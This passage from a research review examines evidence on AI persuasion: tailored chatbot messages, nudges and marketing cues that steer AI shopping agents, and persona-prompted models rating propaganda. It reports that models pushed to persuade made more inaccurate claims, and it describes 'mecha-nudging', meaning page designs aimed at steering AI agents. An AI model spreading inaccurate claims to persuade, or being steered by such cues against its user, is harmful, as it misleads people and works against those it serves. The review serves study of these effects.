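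Here too, the apparent benefit of tailoring depends on the comparison. On NATO, the tailored messages were nearly six times as persuasive as messages tailored to traits the reader didn't have, but a third less persuasive than the general ones. On digital privacy, mismatched messages were just as persuasive as matched ones.

Messages that GPT-4 based on nine traits did about as well as messages based on one, and no single trait was more useful than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people, but gender, education, party, political engagement and religion made no detectable difference. Because they tested six traits, the age difference could be a false positive, or older people may have been easier to persuade with any message.

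### Ratings of a message and changes of mind

Other research from 2024 was more favourable to tailoring. Matz and colleagues reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that AI-written messages matched to people's psychological traits could be more persuasive than untailored ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky's *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reached a similar conclusion about political advertisements matched to personality.

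*Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* (Bernard, 2024) describes studies in which a language model scored real Facebook advertisements for how much they would appeal to people high in openness to experience. Participants then rated how persuasive they found the advertisements and took a personality test. Their ratings tended to fit the model's scores, though the effect was fairly small. In a second set of studies, models rewrote advertisements for people with high or low openness, but a model rather than a human audience judged whether the new versions suited their targets.

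Druckman noted that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness can differ from how much it persuades them. Someone who enjoys new ideas may rate an imaginative advertisement highly and still oppose the candidate as much as before. If a model can write in a style that people with a certain personality like, tailoring will raise their ratings whether or not it affects their opinions. So the favourable results on ratings and the null result on attitudes may both be right.

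In a letter about the null result, Jacob Teeny and Matz argued instead that GPT-4 had hardly tailored its messages, and that simple demographic facts gave it much less to work with than the psychological traits in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the tailoring was slight but defended the demographic data, because party, age and race strongly influence political attitudes and are the kind of information that campaigns actually have. They also pointed out that they had measured attitude change in a large randomised experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

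### Conversations and debates

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and her colleagues compared four ways for GPT-4 to argue against a person's existing views. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. The four strategies were:

- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the recipient's background and views
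- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 made no arguments and asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves, a method that therapists call motivational interviewing

GPT-4 also had the recipient's data in both conversations. The first three strategies on this list did about equally well, mostly changing attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The interview often did worst, and it had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Argyle and her colleagues had expected each strategy to be more effective than the one before it.

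The experiments had enough people to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between strategies, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. Argyle and colleagues also grouped people by their initial views. Some groups moved more than others whatever the strategy, but no strategy clearly worked better for one group than for another. This result would be expected if some groups are easier to persuade in general, although some groups had only about 50 people per strategy.

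The most quoted result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated live online for about ten minutes on subjects such as school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents, human and AI, were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how these conditions changed the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards, compared with debating a person without this information.

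| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | (comparison group) | −16% (−42 to +23%) |
| GPT-4 | +22% (−16 to +77%) | +81% (+26 to +161%) |

The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 had over people. Later papers sometimes treat it as the benefit of tailoring alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. To isolate the effect of tailoring, we divide the odds for GPT-4 with data by the odds for GPT-4 without it, which gives 1.81 / 1.22 ≈ 1.49. If 40% of people would agree after debating GPT-4 without personal data, about 50% would agree after debating GPT-4 with it.

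That would still be a large benefit, but it is very uncertain. The P-value for this comparison is 0.04, which implies a ratio from about 1.02 to 2.2, or between 40.5 and 59% agreeing. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the true effect is probably smaller than this estimate, as with the small experiments on moderators.

In every debate condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, people tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue. Part of the benefit of tailoring may therefore have come from stopping people from talking themselves into their assigned position, which someone reading a leaflet wouldn't do. Salvi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data, so it is hard to tell how it used the information.

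In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared how persuasive AI and people are. The average difference was g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. The model, subject and format together accounted for most of this variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that such an analysis of only 12 results may be fitting noise.

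The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the seven studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about more recent models. It is even weaker evidence about tailoring, because only the debates by Salvi and colleagues included tailored messages.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a paper on donations, comes closer to measuring behaviour. It compared personalised, general and falsely personalised charity appeals written by people and by language models. Personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in the second of its two studies but not in the first. Falsely personalised appeals consistently did worst. The paper suggests that personalisation worked better in the second study because the human writers were addressing their own demographic group. That would explain an improvement in the human appeals more easily than in the AI ones.

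### What improved chatbots more than personal data

The largest experiments on AI persuasion compared tailoring with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. British adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

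The researchers tailored conversations in three ways:

- They gave the model the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with those answers and nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
- They used the same information to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change a person's mind. The system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction.

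Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. No method added more than one point. The earlier experiments on attitudes couldn't show that the benefit was probably real, but this sample was large enough to show that, and to show that the benefit is small.

Here is the same result beside the gains from other changes. Post-training is further training, done after a model has learned from a large body of text, that shapes how it responds.

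| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |

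The largest gain came from post-training that OpenAI had done for its own purposes. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in this post-training but were about the same size. The researchers' own reward model added little more than tailoring did when applied to commercial models, and chance could explain the difference. It was much more useful on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

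The 0.43 points may also understate what a chatbot gains from knowing about someone, because the experiment measures only what advance data add. A model without those data can still read what people write during the conversation and answer their particular objections. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points (52%) more than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight instructions. The instruction to use facts and evidence outperformed a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 27%. Other instructions called for storytelling or moral reframing, and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. This result doesn't refute Feinberg and Willer's experiments, because a model may carry out moral reframing poorly. But it gives a campaign little reason to ask a chatbot to use that technique on everyone.

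To explain the pattern, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that led to more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

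This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or write longer replies. I'm therefore wary of reading the 0.30 as the effect of adding one fact.

Making more claims also led to more errors. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it followed the instruction to use facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. Overall, its claims were accurate less often than those of its less persuasive predecessor, by about 13 percentage points. The reward model also reduced the accuracy of open models, but only by about two points.

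False claims may not be the reason these models persuade. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive (−0.7 points, P = 0.157). *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the British government institute that took part in the study, suggests that errors increase because a model asked for ever more facts runs out of reliable ones. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective options would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

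### A chatbot that reads the body

Unlike demographic facts, a person's state changes during a conversation, and sensors in watches and headsets can record some of it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could use such data to persuade. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. GPT-4 Turbo received the measurements in two of the four conversations, and participants learned about this only after their first two conversations.

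Before they knew, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people shifted an additional 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

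A shift of 0.57 would equal almost 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 20 times the average benefit of tailoring in the large British experiments. An effect that large from tailoring to heart rate and pupils seems unlikely to hold up with more people, and the confidence interval includes effects as small as 1 point.

The measurements also may not have caused the effect. GPT-4 Turbo received them together with instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone, and in the other conversations it received neither. The instructions alone may have changed how it argued. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could be more persuasive whoever is listening. A fairer comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate.

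The study is more useful on the difference between ratings and attitudes. After people learned about the sensors, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The announcement always came halfway through, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of a long session, but the two measures still differed within the same people. One participant said that the chatbot's points were valid but hadn't changed their mind.

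### Why the gains are small

Teeny and Matz argue that demographic data are poor guides, which explains some of the evidence. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old woman with a degree doesn't tell a writer why she opposes sanctions on China. But in the British experiments, people explained their own views in writing, and the model still gained less than a point from reading what they wrote. Tappin and colleagues got a large benefit on one policy from a single trait. Ordinary data can therefore be useful to a system that has learned which messages work on whom, and without that learning, even much richer data may add little. None of the large experiments on attitudes gave a model personality scores, so they leave open whether tailoring to psychological traits works.

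There is better evidence that models tailor badly. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, people who read a tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than others to say it would persuade someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what groups believe, or assume, for example, that all Democrats hold the most common Democratic view. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored and general messages differed in wording but made much the same arguments. They wanted the arguments to be similar so that the comparison would be fair, but this also limited what tailoring could achieve, because two versions of one argument can't produce the crossing pattern in which one advertisement suits Democrats and another suits Republicans.

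The personalised reward model partly addressed the problem of poor tailoring, because it learned from real changes of opinion rather than a model's prediction of what would appeal to a group. It also gained less than a point, which suggests that poor tailoring doesn't fully explain the small gains. However, it could only choose among replies to the same instruction, so it couldn't give facts to one person and a story to another. Tappin and colleagues came closer to doing that.

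The remaining explanation is that a factual argument suits nearly everyone. This fits Coppock's finding that information moves different groups in the same direction, and Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their own results this way. If the message with the most relevant facts works best for almost everybody, information about the issue helps a model more than information about the recipient.

The average advantage of facts doesn't prove this. A gain of 2.3 points could mean 2.3 for everyone, or 4.6 for half of the people and nothing for the rest. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the eight instructions within cohorts. The British experiments may already be large enough. With about 91,000 persuasive conversations, each instruction has roughly 11,400, or 5,700 in each half of the sample. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's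 initial views. The standard error for how much the gap between two instructions differs between the halves is then 20 × √(4 / 5,700) ≈ 0.53, which is small enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points.

I think the last two explanations are both partly right. On ordinary policy questions, people seem to respond to largely the same facts, and models have so far made little use of the remaining differences.

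Tailoring may also help more in a text message or a short advertisement than in a long conversation. In both the debates and the study with sensors, the researchers limited the chatbot to one or two sentences at a time. A persuader with so little space has to choose which points to make, while one who can make 25 claims can cover most of what any listener might care about. It is equally possible that these two studies found larger benefits because they were small.

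## People and language models facing the same choices

This report has so far covered language models as writers of persuasive messages, but they increasingly receive them too. An AI agent is a language model that operates a browser or other software on someone's behalf. A shopper can ask one to find and buy headphones, and it then visits web pages full of badges, defaults and countdown timers that sellers designed for people.

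Every persuasion technique might work better on language models than on people, or some might work better on models and others on people. Researchers have reported that models are far more sensitive to nudges than people are, but also that most marketing doesn't work on models.

### A game of hidden prizes

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave fourteen models a game that Frederick Callaway and colleagues had used to study people. The game shows a table where each column is a basket and each row is a kind of prize. Each kind of prize is worth a certain number of points, and these values add up to 30. Each cell gives the number of that prize in that basket, from 0 to 10, and is hidden until the player opens it. Opening a cell usually deducts 2 points. The player opens as many cells as seem worthwhile and then picks a basket. The score is the total value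 of the prizes in that basket minus the points deducted for opening cells.

Suppose the five prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. Someone who picks a basket at random can expect about five of each prize, or about 150 points. With five baskets, opening the whole row for the 17-point prize uses up 10 points. If this reveals a basket with eight of those prizes instead of five, the three extra prizes add 51 points, far more than the search used. Opening the row for a 1-point prize would be a waste, because three extra prizes would add only 3 points.

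The nudges worked as follows:

- In the default version, the game offered one basket at the start, which the player could accept or decline. It was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value.
- In the suggestion version, the game recommended a random basket and opened one of its fuller cells for free. An early suggestion came at the start. A late one added an extra basket after the player had made a provisional choice.
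- In the highlighting version, cells in one random row cost 1 point to open instead of 3.

Without an offer, people chose the would-be default basket 51% of the time, and most models came close to that. With the offer, people chose it 88% of the time. The table compares several models with people. "No clear difference" means the gap between the model and people wasn't statistically significant.

| | Chose the default | Opened the highlighted row first when another prize was worth more |
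|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No clear difference | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear difference | 97% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 95% |
| o3 Mini | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% |

GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo also took the default at least 99% of the time. But Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo usually didn't follow a second kind of nudge, highlighting. When the highlighted row held the most valuable prize, Claude 3 Haiku opened it first in only 1% of games and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 24%, compared with 94% for people.

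People accepted early suggestions 35% of the time and late ones 25%. At least eight of the fourteen models accepted early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Many also accepted late suggestions more often than people, at rates between 42 and 77%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% of them and o3 Mini 7%. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ clearly from people on either early or late suggestions.

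*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), the first version of this work, tested eight models, all now old. Every one accepted early suggestions more often than people did, and Claude 3 Haiku accepted them 99% of the time. The published version added six models, including all four that responded to suggestions similarly to people.

Reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. Some recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how much of this they do. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal setting, but at medium it took the default less often than people did. More reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened the wrong highlighted row more often at medium effort than at low. In the default game, GPT-5 also cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal, and over 100 times as much at medium.

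### When following a nudge pays

A model that follows a nudge more often than people do isn't necessarily making a mistake. With no default, people earned 161 points on average and the best model, GPT-5, earned 167. With a default, people earned 175. Four of the models that always accepted it earned 179.5 each in the 2025 version. Their scores were identical because they took the same baskets and spent no points on looking. Accepting the default without looking therefore earned more than people's careful play, although nobody had told the models that the default was a good basket.

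The same habit lowered GPT-4o's earnings when the recommendation was random. In the 2025 version, it earned 171 points without suggestions and at most 159 with early ones, a loss of at least 12 points, compared with a gain of about 17 from the default. People earned about the same with or without suggestions. The contrast supports Cherep and colleagues' main complaint, that many models respond to a cue without checking how useful it is, and that a researcher who looks only at earnings can miss this.

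Some of the other differences are harder to call errors. The suggested basket is one of six, so a player who could see every cell would choose it about 17% of the time. When the suggestion came late, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that basket 13% of the time and people chose it 25% of the time. Gemini's rate is closer to 17%, but its difference from the human rate counts against it in the comparison.

Highlighting changes the price of information as well as its presentation. In one example from the game, the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points. If the 13-point row is the cheap one, a cell there is about four fifths as informative as a cell in the 16-point row and costs a third as much. Opening it first is reasonable, but it counts as following a poor nudge.

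### Shopping with two tabs open

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents in a setting closer to ordinary shopping. They built software that changes a web page before an agent receives it. In each trial, the agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and was told to add the best one to the shopping cart. In most trials, the software had placed one of ten sentences under a product's title, such as claims that experts recommended the product, that it was a best seller or that it was available only for the next hour.

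The experiments covered 17 models and 50 pairs of products. Thirty people also made 50 choices each, from the same pairs and with the same sentences. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people and four of the models would choose a product.

| | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | 9.9 | 13.4 | 30.7 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
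| Higher customer rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 33.8 | 77.6 | 2.9 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 31.9 | 15.2 | −0.9 |
| Viewed first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −10.0 | 13.4 | 88.8 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Averaged over the four rows, the models' figures range from 13 to 31 points, compared with 7 for people. But ratings and prices account for much of the average, and an agent told to buy the best product has good reason to prefer one that costs less and has higher ratings.

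The added sentences are the better test of persuasion, and nine of the 17 models responded to them less than people did, so the claim is wrong for most of the models. The median effect was 8.8 points for the models and 9.9 for people. The human figure is only a rough estimate, because its significance level implies that the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points.

A small effect doesn't necessarily mean that a model has good judgement. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, almost always bought whichever product it had viewed first, so no sentence, rating or price had much chance to change its choice.

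The sentences had far more influence when the products were otherwise alike. In a second set of pairs, both products had the same customer rating, and in a third version the software also gave them the same price. GPT-5's response to the sentences rose from 13 points in the original pairs to 22 with equal ratings and 53 with equal prices as well. For o3, the figures were 8, 19 and 48. Many models apparently use a nudge as a tie-breaker when ratings and prices are equal.

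People might do the same, but the 30 participants saw only the original pairs. Their 9.9 points aren't comparable with the 62 that GPT-4o reached on matched products, because the tasks differed as well as the audiences.

The wording also mattered. The most effective sentence, on average across models, called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, and that sentence also seems to account for most of people's response. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came next, but it changes the offer itself, so it isn't a nudge in the sense used here. The warning that a product couldn't be returned also describes a real drawback. A model that reacts to such sentences may be weighing information about the deal.

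### Marketing that fails on models

Sabbah and Acar's *Research* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested eight common promotional devices on four models and found that only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they do human buyers. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. Sabbah and Acar warn that more advanced agents may penalise obvious marketing. They advise sellers to treat each model as a separate market segment and to retest whenever a model changes.

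According to the Global Retail Alliance, the agents chose from a realistic grid of products, some of which carried badges such as money-back guarantees or countdown timers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter 2.5 Flash Lite. All but Flash Lite were also in the two-tab experiments, where the added sentences had an effect of 13 points on GPT-5, 24 on GPT-4.1 Mini and 31 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of models therefore can't explain much of the disagreement.

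The groups disagree about whether nudges work on models partly because they applied different standards. In the two-tab experiments, the effect of the added sentences on original pairs averaged 15 points but ranged from −4 for GPT-4o Mini to 37 for Claude Sonnet 4. Nudges therefore work on models if the standard is the average effect, but not if a nudge has to work on every model. A seller who can't tell which agent is visiting cares about the average, while a company choosing an agent for its staff needs to know how that agent responds.

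### Defaults against customer satisfaction

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) compared two techniques on the same models and varied how much the models reasoned. They sent 3,600 agents, based on six models, to a simulated grocery store to buy six items for a meal with friends. Each item came in two versions, shown side by side with a picture and a brief description.

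For a third of the agents, the store had already selected one version of each item. For another third, the store described one version as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The remaining agents saw neither nudge. Each version was the target for half the agents, so agents that ignored the nudges would choose the target about 50% of the time. Half the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with high reasoning effort.

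| Share choosing the target | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Default | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Defaults and claims about other customers both worked extremely well, but reasoning weakened the effect of defaults and strengthened the effect of the claims. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted this from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. On this view, a default works because people accept it without thinking, so deliberation should weaken it. A claim about other customers works only if the reader takes it in, so deliberation might strengthen it.

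The size of the second effect depends on how we measure it. Halimeh and colleagues report that high reasoning raised susceptibility to the satisfaction claim by about 70%, measured in odds, the ratio of agents that chose the target to agents that didn't. The share of agents that chose the target rose from 96% to 98%, and starting from 96% it could have risen by at most 4 percentage points. Susceptibility to defaults fell by 6 points and could have changed by much more.

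The averages also hide large differences between models. High reasoning reduced how often Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the default from 84% to 48%, which removed the default's effect. It increased how often GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the satisfaction claim from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that product every time with or without reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made it more or less receptive to the claim. Defaults affected the smaller models more, and the satisfaction claim affected the bigger ones more.

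The store was a copy of one that Moritz Ingendahl and colleagues had used with people in 2021. Halimeh and colleagues state that their agents responded more strongly than those people had. But the two experiments took place five years apart and in different languages, and no new human participants used the English version. Ingendahl and colleagues also measured need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, and found that it made only a weak and inconsistent difference to how people responded. But need for cognition is a lasting trait, while reasoning effort is a setting that researchers can assign at random, so the contrast is weak evidence about whether deliberation works differently in people and models.

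### Cue, task or reasoning

Most models may respond to whatever looks like evidence of quality, whether or not it is true, which would explain much of the pattern in these results. Customer ratings were the only device that worked consistently in Sabbah and Acar's tests, and they had a strong effect on most of the 17 models in the two-tab experiments. Halimeh and colleagues call their satisfaction claim a social influence nudge, but it is also a statement about quality and resembles a rating. The Wirecutter sentence reports an expert's verdict. A countdown timer, by contrast, gives a buyer no information about whether the product is good.

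This can't be the whole explanation, because a default in the grocery store carried no information about quality and still influenced most agents. Pressure also worked in some cases. When ratings and prices were equal, all ten sentences in the two-tab experiments had a significant average effect, including the two about scarcity.

The task probably matters just as much. The basket game hides the relevant information and charges for it, so a recommendation saves money. In the grocery store, agents had little to base their choices on except a picture and a few words. With GPT-5, removing differences in rating and price quadrupled the effect of the same sentences in the same store. A model may therefore seem immune to marketing on a page full of other information but follow almost any hint when the hint is all it has.

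Reasoning ability only partly explains which models resist persuasion. It was associated with more resistance in the basket game and with more resistance to defaults in the grocery store. But in the original two-tab pairs, the added sentences shifted the choices of two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 31 points and DeepSeek R1 by 19. They barely affected GPT-4o Mini, an older model without built-in reasoning. All the agents in the two-tab test also had to write out their thoughts before each action. Reasoning can make a model ignore an arbitrary default, but it can also make the model take a dubious claim about quality more seriously.

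This makes it hard to protect agents by removing persuasive cues from the pages they visit. Manuel Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that a company may be able to detect and remove malicious attacks, but nudges will always be there. A filter that deleted every rating and recommendation would also remove much of the information a good shopper needs.

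### A registered test with lotteries

Experimenters can stop a cue from being useful evidence by attaching it to a plainly worse option. Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (*Agentic Marketing*, 2026) registered an experiment of this kind in April 2026. They planned to give the same choices to language models and to 200 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants.

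Each choice is between two simple lotteries, one of which strictly dominates the other. For example, a ticket with a 50% chance of $2 dominates a ticket with a 50% chance of $1, because nobody who wants money has a reason to prefer the second. Every participant sees ten such pairs twice, in one block with a neutral format and in another with a marketing technique promoting the worse lottery. The order of the blocks and the assignment of techniques to pairs are random. One lottery that the participant chose is then played out for real money, up to $2.60.

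The registration lists five techniques, with two pairs for each person:

- salience
- highlighting
- preselection, which makes the worse lottery the default
- confirmshaming, in which the wording makes people feel bad about declining
- obstruction, which puts obstacles in the way of information

The outcome is whether the participant picks the worse lottery. The main analysis tests whether marketing increases these choices more among people than among models. The registration, last updated on 29 April 2026, contains no results and lists no paper.

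In this experiment, any increase in choices of the worse lottery reflects mistakes, whereas following the default in the basket game or customer ratings wasn't necessarily a mistake. Each technique also has its own control, the neutral version of each pair. But the main analysis combines the five techniques, so it measures general susceptibility. The human sample, with 400 choices per technique, is small for testing whether the techniques rank differently for people and models. If about 10% of people pick the worse lottery, the standard error for the difference between two techniques' effects is √(4 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.03, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points but not one of 3.

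The lotteries may also be too easy for models. A model that always works out which ticket is better will never choose the worse one, so all five techniques will have zero effect. That result wouldn't show which technique might work on the model when the better option is less obvious.

### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is that people and models see the same thing. In the basket game, people clicked on a grid, while models received a text table. Even on the same web page, a person may see a bright yellow box where a model that works from the page's code finds a label in the markup. Researchers could avoid this by using plain sentences, or by giving screenshots to models that accept images. Some visual cues do seem to work on both people and models. In a 2026 summary, Cherep and colleagues describe image edits that they had optimised to sway models that accept images, and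 that also worked on people.

In the two-tab experiments, adding a line to the agent's instructions saying that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the added sentences. A line saying that the user valued such recommendations made agents choose the recommended product almost every time. People shop with their own preferences, while a model given none has to rely on a general idea of what is best. A fair experiment would therefore give both the same brief, such as buying for a friend who is short of money.

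Experimenters also need to measure the same outcome in people and models, and both groups need similar room to change their answers. Choosing a product in a shop isn't comparable with rating how persuasive an advertisement seems. If a model already picks the target product nearly every time, or always picks the first product, the experiment can't measure a technique's effect. The experimenters could pilot the choices and keep those in which people and models both split fairly evenly when no technique is used.

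Each technique needs its own control, for the reasons given in the clinic example at the start of the subject. In the basket game, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the default basket in 99% of games with the offer and 34% without it, an effect of 65 percentage points. People chose the same basket in 51% of games without the offer, and the offer raised that by 37 points. For most other models, the largest possible effect was about 50 points because they chose that basket about half the time without the offer.

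Finally, the experiment needs many models. One model is easy to run ten thousand times, but that gives a precise estimate only for that model. On the original two-tab pairs, the effect of the added sentences had a standard deviation of 13.3 points across the 17 models. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error of the average is 13.3 / √17 ≈ 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for models in general runs from about 8 to 22 points, which includes the 9.9 points for people. With four models, the standard error would be 6.7 points however many times we ran each one.

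Even 3.2 is too optimistic, because ten of the 17 models came from OpenAI and probably resemble one another. The models a company offers also change every few months, so a ranking of which techniques work on models is likely to become outdated sooner than one for people.

With these requirements met, suppose a store tests three techniques on people and on a wide range of models. All the figures in this table are invented:

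| Rise in the share choosing the promoted product (invented) | Default | Rating claim | Countdown timer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +14 points | +5 points | +8 points | +9 points |
| Models | +6 points | +18 points | +3 points | +9 points |

People and models are equally susceptible overall, but defaults work best on people and rating claims work best on models. A researcher who tested only defaults would find that people are easier to influence, and one who tested only rating claims would find the opposite. Both results would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from either that models are more or less persuadable than people overall.

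If half of the store's visitors were agents, the best single technique would be the rating claim, which would gain 11.5 points on average. Showing people the default and agents the rating claim would gain 16 points. A store can often recognise automated visitors, so it could show each group a different page without knowing anything about an individual.

Influencing AI agents may not require separate pages for them and for people. Frey and Ethayarajh's *Mecha-nudges for Machines* uses "mecha-nudging" to mean subtle changes in presentation that influence AI agents without materially worsening the choice for people. In the table, such a change would be a fourth column with a large number for models and a zero for people.

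A difference as large as the one between defaults and rating claims would be easy to detect. Defaults work better than rating claims by 9 points among people and worse by 12 among models, a gap of 21 points. Testing both techniques on both audiences, with a separate control for each technique, takes eight cells, and about 360 choices in each would give an 80% chance of finding the gap, even if choices were evenly split. About 1,400 of those choices would come from people, slightly fewer than the 30 participants made in the two-tab experiments. Choices by the same person aren't fully independent, so a careful study would spread them over more people.

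## Propaganda shown to language models that play partisans

Researchers can have a language model stand in for a person by giving it a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. If a model playing a conservative responded to propaganda as conservatives do, a campaign could try every technique on every audience in an afternoon. This shortcut would be valuable because, by the earlier calculation, detecting modest differences between audiences for political advertisements could take 840,000 people.

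Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, gave real propaganda to models in partisan roles. They used tweets from the beginning of the war between Russia and Ukraine and passages from online news articles, all of which human annotators had already labelled. They kept messages with one of four techniques:

- loaded language, or emotionally charged wording
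- name-calling, which attaches a label that the audience fears or loves
- slogans, short phrases that work as emotional appeals
- appeals to fear or prejudice, which try to arouse anxiety, a sense of threat or hostility

Unlike the health warnings, these fear appeals don't have to recommend any action, so efficacy isn't a factor. Antelmi and colleagues added an equal number of messages that used no technique, for a total of 7,730 tweets and 3,532 news passages.

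Six small open models, all from 2024, then rated how likely they were to endorse each message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Each model rated the messages in three roles: a typical social media user, a left-leaning user and a right-leaning user.

### What the technique adds for each persona

The results come from a regression, in which the average for each combination is a sum of coefficients. For tweets, the starting point is 2.916, the neutral persona's average for messages without a technique. The right-leaning persona adds 0.518 and a technique subtracts 0.813, but the two together add back 0.810, which gives 3.431. The same sums give the other averages (the effects come from unrounded figures):

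| Average rating | Without a technique | With a technique | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, neutral persona | 2.92 | 2.10 | −0.81 |
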